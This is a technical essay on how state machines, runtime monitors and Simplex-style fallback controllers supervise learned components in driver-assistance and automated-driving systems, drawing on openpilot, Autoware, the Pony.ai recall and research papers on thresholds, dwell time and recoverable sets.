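openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, steers and controls the speed of an ordinary car while the human driver watches the road. In *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, kvynlim lists two driving networks, one for vision and one for policy, and a control loop that runs 100 times a second with hand-written controllers for steering and speed. A state machine with five states surrounds the networks and the control loop.

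| State | Who is driving | Event that keeps the machine in this state |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | The driver | None needed |
| preEnabled | The driver, who has asked to engage but is still holding the brake, for example | Pre-enable |
| enabled | openpilot | None needed |
| softDisabling | openpilot, while a countdown warns the driver to take over | Soft-disable |
| overriding | Both: the driver is steering or pressing the accelerator | Override |

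None of these states represents an intersection or a pedestrian. The state machine controls whether the driver or the software may drive, but the networks and controllers make the driving decisions, so the machine can't block a particular bad manoeuvre. Its main job is to disengage the software when the driver or a fault requires it.

Qodo's *Testing State Machine Transitions in openpilot Self-Driving System* reproduces the unit tests for this job. One test puts the machine into each of its five states, sends "immediate disable" together with the event that normally keeps the machine in that state, and checks that the result is "disabled". A second test does the same for a disable request from the driver. Both tests create a conflict within a single tick, as in the bus and lidar example, and require the same outcome regardless of the order of the code. Because they loop over the full list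 of states, they crash if a programmer adds a sixth state without specifying which events keep the machine there, so someone has to consider how the new state should respond.

The openpilot test for a soft disable checks less than intended because one line lacks a pair of brackets. The test skips preEnabled, where openpilot considers "no entry" events instead. For the other states, it is meant to check that the machine moves to softDisabling, or stays in disabled if it began there. Without the brackets, unless the machine began in disabled, Python evaluates only the constant "softDisabling", which always counts as true, so the test passes whatever the machine did. A separate test of the countdown checks the move from enabled to softDisabling, but nothing in the file checks the move from overriding, which the car needs if the camera fails while the driver is pressing the accelerator.

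A second layer of protection runs on separate hardware. The panda, a small device that connects openpilot to the car's internal network, has a variable called "controls_allowed" that determines whether control messages may pass. Pressing the brake must always clear this variable immediately, according to comma.ai's undated post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. The panda also limits what the messages can command. Under its steering limit, the car must take at least 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways at maximum actuation, according to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*.

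A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on either side, so a policy that steers as hard as the panda allows can put a wheel over the line in less than 0.9 seconds. The panda limits only how sharply the car moves, so it does not stop a policy that drifts gently towards a parked lorry.

The post concludes that openpilot's functional safety doesn't depend on the neural network, since a driver can always take over and the panda restrains sudden movements. It adds that doing nothing is always safe in a level 2 system, where the human must supervise constantly. However, the first principle of comma.ai's safety model is that the driver is paying attention, and openpilot checks this partly with a learned driver-monitoring model. The brake pedal and steering limits are therefore independent of learned components, but the driver's reaction, which both are meant to make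 possible, depends partly on one.

### A learned selector

A learned selector receives a description of the scene and returns the name of a state, or a score for each state. In the hypothetical car, it might choose between keeping in lane, changing lanes and passing a parked vehicle. A cautious designer treats its output as a request that the state machine's guards can reject. For example, the guards block a lane change while the lidar is unavailable, however high its score.

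This arrangement relies on every permitted choice being tolerable, even when it isn't the best one. If the selector outputs "overtake" when the vehicle ahead is only waiting at a red light, and the guards test only for oncoming traffic, the car will pull out into the opposite lane. When two manoeuvres have nearly equal scores, small changes in the image can reverse their order several times a second, and the car switches back and forth between them. The state machine also needs a rule for what to do when it refuses a choice. Staying in the current state is a reasonable default in lane keeping, but not halfway through a lane change.

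The selector in Autoware's new architecture instead chooses a trajectory by explicit rules. According to Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, it merges the candidates from all the planners, then removes any that fail a safety gate, which checks the vehicle's limits, map boundaries, traffic lights and crosswalks. It scores the rest by safety risk, by which planner produced them and by optional quality measures, and sends the highest-scoring one to the controller. Learned components can therefore propose trajectories, but rules determine which one is used. An engineer can trace a bad choice to a particular check or score, which would be much harder if a network ranked the trajectories.

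Autoware 2.0.0 includes the packages for this selector but doesn't launch them. For now, it passes the learned planner's first candidate to the older validator. The Diffusion Planner also produces only one candidate by default, so a selector with no other source could only accept or reject it. The intended backup for a rejected trajectory is a simple planner that follows the centre of the lane, but Autoware 2.0.0 doesn't launch that either.

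### A learned monitor

A monitor may output only one bit, "fault" or "no fault", which the supervisor can use to stop the car. If the monitor misses a fault, the supervisor stays in its normal state, while a false alarm can make the car brake in traffic for no reason. Designers choose thresholds and filters to balance these two errors.

openpilot's driver monitoring shows that the right response to a trigger may not be a transition. In one published version of its event list, a distracted driver eventually gets a full-screen warning to disengage immediately, but this event doesn't move the machine to "disabled". Doing so would hand the car to the person least ready to drive it. A separate event, for a driver whose distraction has gone too far, prevents the system from being engaged again.

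Autoware has no human to hand over to in its default setup, so alarms lead to a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which the MRM handler selects. Autoware's *Fail-safe* lists four states for the manoeuvre's progress: normal, operating, succeeded and failed. The vehicle can stop comfortably, pull over or make an emergency stop. The first two can change into an emergency stop, but an emergency stop can't change back into a gentler manoeuvre. The standard launch settings disable pulling over.

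Autoware's *mrm_handler* takes as inputs the car's motion, the control and operation modes, the status of each stopping manoeuvre, and a message about which modes and manoeuvres are available. If that message fails to arrive for more than 0.5 seconds, the handler orders an emergency stop. At 15 metres a second, the car travels 7.5 metres before the timeout expires. The handler thus treats a missing message as a fault, whereas a guard on an object list treats the absence of a pedestrian as a sign that the way is clear. The documentation describes a car whose manoeuvre has succeeded as "in a safe condition", but none of the handler's inputs describes the road around the car, including whether a lorry is approaching from behind.

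A learned monitor could connect to this machine through the Autoware service that lets outside applications request a minimal risk manoeuvre. A request makes autonomous driving unavailable and stays in force until the same sender cancels it, so the car stays stopped if the monitor crashes after sending one. If the monitor crashes beforehand, the car drives on without it unless something else checks that the monitor is running.

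Without a latch, the handler returns to normal as soon as the fault clears, unless the user has turned on an option that prevents it. A learned monitor whose output flickers could therefore make the car brake, release and brake again. The section on assumptions and known limits in the handler's documentation contains only "TBD".

### Two channels side by side

All these supervisors depend to some extent on the system they supervise. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang et al., 2018) separates the two more thoroughly. The nominal channel does all the normal driving and may contain opaque learned components. A simpler supervisor channel runs beside it, with its own sensors, and can bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The supervisor channel is a reduced driving system as well as a state machine, because just stopping can be dangerous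 on a motorway or in a tunnel.

The supervisor channel contains two loops. One monitors the nominal channel and determines when to take control from it. The other continually analyses the situation and plans a safe manoeuvre, even while the nominal channel is driving, so that a plan is ready when control switches. Both channels send commands to the same platform, which consists of the steering, brakes, propulsion and power supply.

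The watching loop applies two kinds of constraint. Internal constraints concern the health of the nominal channel and the platform. The nominal channel may report its own error, for example, or the car's observed path may deviate from the planned one. External constraints concern the traffic situation. Törngren and colleagues define a situation as acceptable when

*R̂*(*m*, Δ*t*) < *R*<sub>max</sub>

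Here *m* is the observed behaviour of the surroundings, *R̂* is the estimated risk over the next Δ*t* seconds, and *R*<sub>max</sub> is the highest risk the designers accept. Δ*t* has to be long enough to react.

If another driver swerves in front of the car, the nominal channel should respond with its own safety manoeuvre, so high risk alone doesn't cause a takeover. The supervisor channel takes over if that manoeuvre doesn't happen or if an internal constraint fails during it. It also takes over if an external constraint fails in an ordinary situation, because the failure is attributed to an undetected error in the nominal channel. Returning control to the nominal channel is left as a possible extension.

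Törngren and colleagues draw the car's overall behaviour as a hierarchical state machine. One super-state covers all driving without a critical error in the driving system, and a generalised transition leads out of it when an error occurs. The diagram also has a state for undetected hazards, from which the car may crash, recover by luck or detect the problem later. This state is worth including because the transition out of the super-state can fire only if something detects the error.

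### What independence requires

The value of a second channel depends on how often both channels miss the same obstacle. Suppose the nominal channel misses one dangerous obstacle in 10,000 and the supervisor channel misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle once in 10 million. But suppose one in ten of the nominal channel's misses has a cause, such as dense fog, that always makes the supervisor channel miss the obstacle too. Both then miss about one obstacle in 100,000, which is 100 times as often, even though the nominal channel's own miss rate is unchanged.

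The supervisor channel first needs separate sensors, and Törngren and colleagues specify an additional set for it. These sensors must also fail under different conditions from the existing ones, since a second camera behind the same dirty windscreen adds little. Törngren and colleagues prefer transparent algorithms based on explicit models for this channel, partly because engineers can check them and partly because they should make different mistakes from a learned detector.

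The information that passes between the channels can undo this separation. In the proposed design, the nominal channel sends the supervisor channel its list of nearby objects, their expected intentions and its own planned path. The supervisor channel can use the planned path to check whether the car follows it. The object list is riskier, because if the supervisor channel uses it to decide whether the path is clear, both channels will miss any pedestrian the nominal channel misses. To stay independent, the supervisor channel has to base that decision on the second set of sensors and use the nominal channel's list only for comparison.

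Both channels also depend on the shared platform. Törngren and colleagues assume that engineers can make most of it fault-tolerant, but accept that some faults, such as a flat tyre, can't be tolerated. Each channel also needs protection from the other's failure. In one inexpensive design, the supervisor channel sends a regular "live" signal. If the signal stops, the nominal channel must bring the car to a minimal risk condition because it no longer has a backup.

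The list of hazards is a subtler common cause of failure. The same external constraints guide the design of both channels, so if the analysts overlooked a hazard, both designs will probably omit it, no matter how different their sensors and code are. A general risk estimate computed during driving may catch some of these cases. But the paper gives neither channel the task of detecting common-cause faults during driving, so engineers have to prevent them beforehand.

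The paper also leaves open whether the supervisor channel can make up for the limits of learned perception, as opposed to crashed software or broken hardware. A simpler, more defensive detector might detect a pedestrian the network missed, but it might also stop the car for a shadow. The supervisor channel overrides the learned one when they disagree, so each of its false alarms interrupts the journey and may create a new hazard. This is a position paper that describes no working vehicle, so it does not measure how often either outcome would occur.

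openpilot avoids most of this difficulty because its panda needs very little information. It can check a brake pedal and a steering command without recognising anything on the road, and its fallback is the driver. A car with no driver needs a second channel that can perceive. Autoware's long-term plan includes one, a "safety guardian" that would compare a learned driving model's output with separate perception based on lidar and radar. The plan allows that perception to be either rule-based or learned. If it is learned, and both networks train on the same labelled recordings, an object that the people labelling them overlooked may be invisible to both.

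## Turning uncertain outputs into triggers

A learned detector usually outputs a score rather than a yes or no. While the hypothetical car waits for the bus, its detector might give "bus gone" a score of 0.73, then 0.61 a tenth of a second later, then 0.78. The "resume" transition either fires or doesn't, so someone has to write a rule that turns these scores into an event. Such rules typically use a threshold, a count of consecutive frames, separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state, a minimum time in each state, and a timeout. Each one trades false alarms against misses or delay.

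### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule fires the trigger when the score crosses a fixed value. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, provide data on what happens when that value moves. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short statement of its intended manoeuvre alongside each trajectory. Their monitor asks a language model to score, from 1 to 5, how well the trajectory matches the statement. In a test set of 100 pairs, human annotators had found 26 mismatches. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the reported rates correspond to these counts:

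| Alarm when the score is | Mismatches caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 or lower | 21 | 4 |
| 3 or lower | 25 | 17 |
| 4 or lower | 26 | about 50 |

The best threshold depends on what the trigger does. Yu and colleagues suggest the strictest threshold for a drastic response, such as a fallback manoeuvre, and the loosest for a minor one, such as logging the plan for review. A supervisor can use several thresholds at once. For example, the car might slow down a little at a score of 3 but pull over only at a score of 1.

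A detector that gives a score of 0.9 is not necessarily right 90% of the time, so a designer can't choose a threshold by treating scores as probabilities. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) note in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that neural networks tend to be overconfident and can be wrong with high confidence when conditions differ from training. The threshold therefore has to come from tests, and it applies only to the version of the network tested, since retraining can change which situations score above 0.9.

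### Requiring several frames in a row

A persistence count fires the trigger only after several consecutive frames agree. Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second and gives a false alarm in 1% of them, or 360 an hour. If the errors are independent, requiring three in a row cuts false triggers to about 0.04 an hour, or one every 28 hours.

But false alarms, like misses, tend to persist from one frame to the next. Suppose a false alarm continues into the next frame with probability 0.8. The average burst then lasts five frames, so the same 360 false frames an hour form 72 bursts. A burst reaches its third frame with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so about 46 bursts an hour still fire the trigger. That is over a thousand times the number calculated by assuming that errors are independent.

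| Frames required in a row | False triggers an hour, independent errors | False triggers an hour, persistent errors | Added delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 356 | 72 | none | none |
| 2 | 3.6 | 58 | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 46 | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| 10 | practically none | 10 | 0.9 s | 13.5 m |
| 35 | practically none | 0.04 | 3.4 s | 51 m |

To cut triggers from persistent errors to 0.04 an hour, the supervisor would have to wait for 35 frames, and the car would travel another 51 metres. The acceptable delay depends on the car's speed and surroundings. Adding a second sensor that fails for different reasons may help more than waiting for more frames.

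The delays in the table apply only if the detector sees a real hazard in every frame. If it sees the hazard in only half of the frames, at random, getting three detections in a row takes 14 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds, because each miss resets the count. Triggering on a single detection would take two frames on average.

Yu and colleagues tested persistence on 92 of their pairs, using a smaller language model as the judge and plans a tenth of a second apart. Acting on a single alarm caught 22 of 25 mismatches, with 16 false alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row caught 15, with 2 false alarms. Requiring three in a row caught 11, still with 2 false alarms. Requiring two out of three caught fewer mismatches than acting on a single alarm and produced more false alarms.

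The second frame helped about as much as it would if errors in the two frames were independent, perhaps because this judge samples its answers at random and can give different answers for similar plans. Errors caused by a dirty camera lens would not vary randomly in this way, so a second frame may help less with them. The test also ran offline, and the judge took about 30 seconds per plan, far too slow to check ten plans a second.

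A designer can also limit false alarms over a whole run instead of frame by frame. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a learned barrier certificate, a function meant to show that a robot will stay out of unsafe situations. The monitor accumulates evidence against the certificate as the robot moves. If the certificate is valid, the chance of any alarm during the run is at most a chosen value α, such as 5%.

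The designer can also make early false alarms rarer by raising a shaping parameter *a* above its minimum of 1, but this slows detection of a certificate that fails early. The chance of a false alarm by step *t* of an episode with *K* steps is at most α*a*<sup>−(*K* − *t*)</sup>. For α = 5% and *a* = 1.01, the chance of a false alarm by 200 steps before the end is at most about 0.7%. This limit covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

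### Separate thresholds for entering and leaving

Suppose a learned monitor scores how clear the car's camera image is, and the supervisor enters DEGRADED when the score falls below 0.5. In light rain, noise alone might move the score back and forth between 0.48 and 0.52. With a single threshold, the supervisor then chatters, switching between DRIVE and DEGRADED several times a second. Each switch replaces the controller and changes the speed limit.

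Hysteresis uses two thresholds. The car might enter DEGRADED when the score falls below 0.4 and return to DRIVE only when it rises above 0.6, so a wobble of 0.04 can no longer cause repeated switching. But lowering the entry threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 makes the car enter DEGRADED two seconds later if the score is falling by 0.05 a second. A more cautious design keeps the entry threshold at 0.5 and raises the exit threshold to 0.7. The car then reacts to rain as early as before but stays in DEGRADED longer.

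The same idea works for choosing between controllers. In TU Delft's course slides, the supervisor keeps the current controller until another one beats it by a fixed margin. Hespanha and Morse use a ratio instead in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. With their constant *h* set to 0.25, the supervisor switches only when another controller's error measure falls to 80% of the current controller's. A ratio works equally well for large and small errors, whereas a fixed margin suited to large errors could block every switch when the errors are small.

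### Minimum dwell time

Frequent switching between controllers can make a vehicle unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. For example, a simplified vehicle might have two errors, sideways offset and heading, in arbitrary units. At each step, controller A halves both errors but adds twice the old heading error to the offset. Controller B halves both errors but adds twice the old offset to the heading error.

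Suppose the heading error starts at 1 and the offset at 0. Under A alone, the offset rises to 2 and then dies away. B alone also removes any error eventually. But if the supervisor alternates between them at every step, the heading error is 4.25 after two steps and 19 after four, and it keeps growing about 4.5-fold every two steps. This happens because each controller increases the error that the other amplifies, and neither runs long enough for the halving to outweigh that growth.

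Holding each controller for longer fixes this. If each runs for five steps at a time, the heading error falls to 0.39 after ten steps and keeps shrinking. Four steps each is slightly too few, and the errors grow by a little under 1% per cycle.

*Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) treats stability under arbitrary switching and stability under restricted switching as separate problems. One restriction is a minimum dwell time, which requires the supervisor to wait at least τ seconds between switches. For a family of stable linear systems, a long enough τ guarantees stability.

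The reason is easiest to see with an energy-like measure of error for each controller. While a controller runs, its own measure shrinks at least as fast as e<sup>−2λ*t*</sup>. At a switch, the supervisor changes to the next controller's measure, which may be larger by a factor of up to μ. The error therefore shrinks overall if the decay between switches outweighs the jump:

τ > ln μ / (2λ)

If λ is 0.5 per second and μ is 10, τ must exceed 2.3 seconds.

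A strict dwell time conflicts with safety because it would delay a switch away from a learned controller that has just gone wrong. Hespanha and Morse prove a more useful result, which requires a limit only on the average switching rate. In any interval of length *T*, the supervisor may switch at most *N*<sub>0</sub> + *T*/τ times, where *N*<sub>0</sub> is an allowance for short bursts. The system is stable for any *N*<sub>0</sub> if τ is large enough, although a larger burst can cause a larger temporary error.

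The supervisor can therefore leave the learned controller at any moment, as long as it then stays with the fallback controller for a minimum time. Each round trip contains two switches, so a minimum of 4.6 seconds gives the required average of 2.3 seconds per switch.

The result requires every controller to be stable and to steer towards the same resting point. A learned driving policy may not meet these conditions, and a controller that keeps driving does not share a resting point with one that stops. Hespanha and Morse extend the theorem to some nonlinear systems but warn that a fixed dwell time can be disastrous in others, because the error can grow without limit before the supervisor may switch again. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, also list instability from alternating controllers as a risk of pairing a neural network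 with a safe backup. For a learned policy, there is usually no theorem that supplies the dwell time, so it has to be tested.

### When no answer arrives

A timeout lets the supervisor treat a missing output as a trigger. Networks need one because their computing time varies. Nesti and colleagues point out that graphics processors make networks faster on average but introduce highly variable delays. Their architecture can switch to the backup controller when the network misses a deadline.

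Choosing a timeout involves the same tradeoff as choosing a threshold. If a detector sends 36,000 messages an hour and one gap in a thousand exceeds 0.3 seconds, a timeout of 0.3 seconds fires 36 times an hour on a working detector. A longer timeout fires less often but lets the car drive longer on old information.

A second kind of timeout limits how long the machine may stay in one state. If the car has waited two minutes for the bus, the supervisor can prompt the remote operator to check. This catches a detector whose outputs keep arriving on time but wrongly indicate that the bus is still there.

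*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a learned component should report "unknown" when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. The designer then has to decide how each trigger should treat "unknown". It should count as no for "bus gone" and as yes for "pedestrian ahead". A car designed this way will stop often if its detector often reports "unknown", but the supervisor can distinguish an empty road from one the detector can't assess.

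### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A component can report "unknown" only if something detects inputs that the component can't handle reliably. A common approach is a monitor that measures how far an input lies from the training data. In recent tests, these monitors had high rates of both false alarms and misses.

Yu and colleagues adapted SelfOracle, which trains a network to compress and rebuild images of ordinary driving and treats a badly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. They set its threshold so that about 5% of ordinary driving would trigger an alarm. On the 100 test cases, one version flagged 3 of the 9 unsafe plans and 16 of the 91 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 18%. Another version flagged 3 safe plans and none of the unsafe ones. Nine unsafe plans are too few for a precise miss rate, but the increase in false alarms from the intended 5% to 18% shows that a threshold calibrated on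 one set of scenes can transfer poorly to another. The monitor that compared the written statement with the trajectory flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe plans, with 18 to 38 false alarms depending on the judge.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, looked for frames in which a lidar detector had missed a road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead of the car. About 15% of their 6,019 test frames contained such a miss. A monitor that measured each frame's distance from the most similar error-free training frames flagged 66% of these frames, but also 50% of the others.

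The detector's own confidence was misleading as a warning of missed objects. Frames with a miss tended to contain more objects, and so probably had higher top scores. Also, when the detector overlooks an object completely, it outputs no low-confidence detection that could serve as a trigger.

The TRIM monitor itself learns to predict misses from short sequences of the detector's internal activity. It did better than the distance measure, but the trade remained steep:

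| Frames with a miss that TRIM catches | Good frames that cause a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

Even at the 50% setting, only about one alarm in four would be correct. Some of the missed road users may have posed no danger, because the test counted any miss in the corridor. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as a lightweight extra signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

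Unfamiliarity may be the wrong thing to measure, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite a survey that makes this point in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their RiskMonitor instead predicts whether a driving network's planned path will come too close to another road user. They tested it with four such networks on recorded drives, so the car did not follow the networks' plans. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within one metre of where another road user actually went.

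They also counted consecutive alarms as a single event, since one situation affects several overlapping predictions. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, the better version of RiskMonitor caught between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the driving network. With one false alarm allowed every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%.

One false alarm every two minutes is 30 an hour, which is unusable if each one stops the car. Xiong and colleagues could not measure a more realistic rate, such as one an hour, because their test data covered only 50 minutes of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour requires about three hours of driving without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.04 an hour requires about 75 hours.

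In simulation, making the car brake to a standstill when RiskMonitor raised an alarm cut one driving network's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. But every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so braking was nearly always reasonable. The experiment could not measure the harm from unnecessary braking on an ordinary road.

### The Pony.ai crash

A false alarm from a diagnostic caused a crash on 28 October 2021, when a test car from the driverless-car developer Pony.ai hit a street sign on a median in Fremont, California. The car was in driverless mode, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2022). Pony.ai's collision report to the state, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021), says the car had turned right and was changing lanes to the left when it hit the divider and the sign. The car's front and underside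 were moderately damaged, and nobody was hurt.

That account doesn't mention a fault, but Pony.ai's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (March 2022), describes one. One of the planning system's diagnostic checks tested whether the car's location data matched. A small rounding error made the check report a false mismatch and shut down the automated driving system. Less than two and a half seconds later, in the filing's words, "the vehicle's momentum caused it to collide" with the sign.

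Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit on 19 November (Claims Journal, 2021). In February 2022, NHTSA told Pony.ai that it believed the system had a safety defect. The company then filed what the regulator called the first recall of an automated driving system (Insurance Journal, 2022). NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether Pony.ai's crash reports had been timely and accurate.

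The recall filing mentions neither a state machine nor a learned component, so calling the diagnostic a supervisor is an inference from its ability to end automated driving. The filing also doesn't say what the car was designed to do after a shutdown, but it does state that shutting the system down in a moving car can itself increase the risk of a collision.

Rounding errors can make exact comparisons fail. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3. The usual remedy is a threshold, such as treating two positions as equal if they differ by less than a centimetre. The filing says only that the corrected code interprets rounding errors properly. A persistence count might not have helped, because repeating a calculation with the same inputs produces the same rounding error.

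## Switching to a trusted controller in time

A supervisor can detect a fault correctly and still act too late. If a car is 5 metres from a wall and approaching it at 15 metres a second, no controller can prevent a crash. The supervisor therefore has to take control from the learned component while the replacement controller can still keep the vehicle or robot safe.

The Simplex architecture is widely used for switching to a trusted controller. A learned or otherwise unverified controller normally drives the machine, while a fallback controller stands by. A monitor measures the machine's situation at regular intervals, and a switching rule selects the controller based on those measurements. This forms a state machine with two states, "learned control" and "fallback control", and the switching rule supplies the guards on the transitions between them.

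Nesti and colleagues recount that engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. A neural network is much like an untested upgrade, because it may outperform the old controller but has no proof of safety.

### When learned control may continue

The switching rule depends on the recoverable set, *S*, which contains the physical situations from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Each situation is described by quantities such as position, speed and heading. The car 5 metres from the wall is outside *S*, although it hasn't touched anything.

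Suppose the monitor makes a decision every Δ seconds. If it leaves the learned controller in charge now, it cannot intervene until the next decision. In the meantime, the learned controller may send any command that the steering, throttle and brakes can carry out. Let Reach(*x*, Δ) be every situation the machine could get into within Δ seconds, starting from its present situation *x*. Learned control may continue only if

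Reach(*x*, Δ) ⊆ *S*

In words, every situation the machine could reach before the next decision must be recoverable. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over immediately.

If the test passes, the machine will still be in *S* at the next decision, whatever the learned controller does. If the test fails at that point, the fallback controller takes over inside *S*, where by definition it can keep the machine safe. This argument depends on only one property of the learned controller, its range of possible commands, so retraining the network doesn't invalidate it. The argument also depends on the measured situation, the prediction and the recoverable set all being correct.

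### Braking for an obstacle

Suppose the fallback controller brakes in a straight line at 6 m/s², and the brakes act 0.2 seconds after the decision to use them. At 15 m/s, the car travels 3 metres before the brakes act and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking, a total of 21.75 metres. If the monitor decides ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres before the next decision. The fallback controller must therefore take over if a stationary obstacle is less than 23.25 metres ahead.

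That figure assumes a steady speed, but Reach also covers acceleration by the learned controller. If the controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² until the brakes act, the car would reach 15.9 m/s and need 25.7 metres to stop. A supervisor that used only the current speed would then switch too late.

The same calculation gives a speed limit. If the sensors detect obstacles only within 20 metres, the speed *v* has to satisfy

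0.3*v* + *v*² / 12 ≤ 20

so the car must stay below about 13.8 m/s, again assuming a steady speed. Above that, the car may already be outside *S* when it first detects an obstacle, and no switching rule can help. If fog reduces the detection distance to 10 metres, the limit falls to 9.3 m/s. The supervisor therefore has to limit the car's speed even when there is no obstacle in view.

### Calculating the recoverable set

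One formula describes the recoverable set of a car braking in a straight line. Finding the set for machines that can also skid, tip or swing requires more general methods.

One method uses a Lyapunov function *V*(*x*), the energy-like measure of error behind the dwell-time rule. *V* shrinks while the fallback controller runs, so if it starts at or below a value *c*, it stays at or below *c*. The region *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is therefore recoverable if *c* is small enough to exclude every unsafe situation. Learned control may continue only if *V*(*x*′) ≤ *c* for every situation *x*′ the machine could reach before the next decision.

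Nesti and colleagues used this form on a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motorised arm. A small neural network kept the rod upright. Their function is *V*(*x*) = *x*<sup>T</sup>*Px*, where *x* lists two angles and two angular speeds and *P* is a fixed matrix, scaled so that *c* = 1. The region is therefore an ellipsoid. Calculating *V* took less than half a microsecond. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network's commands brought it close to instability, and the monitor switched to a simple linear controller, which recovered it.

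However, their monitor tests only the current situation, so a single bad command could in principle take the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the next test. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next step, but they left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. The problem never arose in their experiments, which suggests a comfortable margin but does not prove that the pendulum will always remain recoverable.

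The other method calculates the reachable situations directly. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds it into a programming framework for robots. The rule applies to the next two decision periods (2Δ), which allows one period until the next decision and another for the fallback controller to start running. In the car, the 0.2-second latency covers the second delay. The recoverable set can have any shape, so the fallback controller can often take over later than it would with an ellipsoid. However, calculating reachable sets can be slow, so for a drone among known, stationary obstacles, Desai and colleagues worked out in advance the zone from which it could hit something within 2Δ.

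On a course of four waypoints, the drone took 10 seconds on average with an unverified controller, which could let it collide with obstacles. It took 14 seconds when switching between that controller and the fallback controller, and 24 seconds with the fallback controller alone.

In 104 hours of simulation, fallback controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times. The unverified controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. There were also 34 crashes in which the monitor had switched to the fallback controller, but the computer did not run it in time. If these crashes were in addition to the 109 successful takeovers, almost a quarter of the dangerous situations ended in a crash.

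The crashes don't contradict the safety theorem, which assumes that the fallback controller runs on schedule. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes. Nesti and colleagues ran the pendulum's monitor and fallback controller on such a system and isolated both from the network's software. Their monitor also switches to the fallback controller when the network misses a deadline, which matters because the slowest measured round trip through the network took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control period.

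### Giving control back

When the supervisor returns control after a takeover, it switches from a controller that engineers have verified to a learned one that they haven't, sometimes moments after the learned controller caused the problem. If it does this at the edge of the recoverable set, the next test could fail at once and the supervisor would start chattering, or switching rapidly between the two controllers.

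Desai and colleagues therefore return control to the learned controller only within a smaller set of states. From anywhere in this set, the machine must stay safe for 2Δ whatever commands it receives. The fallback controller must also be guaranteed to bring the machine into this set eventually, or the learned controller might never regain control. For the drone's battery, the fallback controller takes over when the worst possible drain over 2Δ could leave too little charge to land. It returns control only when the charge is above 85%.

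The pendulum's fallback controller takes over when *V* reaches 1 and gives control back when *V* falls below 0.1. Because *V* is quadratic, a deviation in any given direction has to shrink to about 32% of the size it has at the takeover boundary before the fallback controller gives control back.

These conditions describe the machine's physical situation, not the health of the learned component. If low sun blinds a car's camera, the fallback controller can slow the car to a safe speed and then hand control back to a network that still can't detect anything. A monitor with its own view of the road would take over again, so the car might stay safe but keep alternating between driving and braking. The designer can require the network to pass a separate health test before it regains control, or involve a person. On a rover that Nesti and colleagues also built, a human operator has to acknowledge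 each safety stop before the network can drive again. This is easy in a laboratory corridor, but a car could block traffic while it waits for an operator.

Some designs avoid an abrupt switch by blending the two controllers' commands. But if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the average may steer straight into it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists such cancellation as one reason blended control is hard to certify. It also discusses safety filters, which change each unsafe command as little as possible. Filters can chatter near the boundary of the safe region, and for some machines the filter's calculation may not finish in time.

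### When nobody can verify the fallback controller

Verifying a fallback controller can itself be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that there is no direct way to construct one when the machine's equations are nonlinear. Their design checks individual plans instead. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
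2. A fallback planner, which may also be a neural network, adds commands that should bring the machine to a situation where it can remain safe indefinitely. A car might pull over and stop.
3. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If it is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command from the last sequence it stored.

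The machine therefore always has a checked plan, even if both controllers produce nonsense. A monitor that rejected every proposal would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem. If the learned controller proposes only recoverable commands, the planner finds a safe sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts that sequence, the learned controller's commands always go through. It also regains control as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

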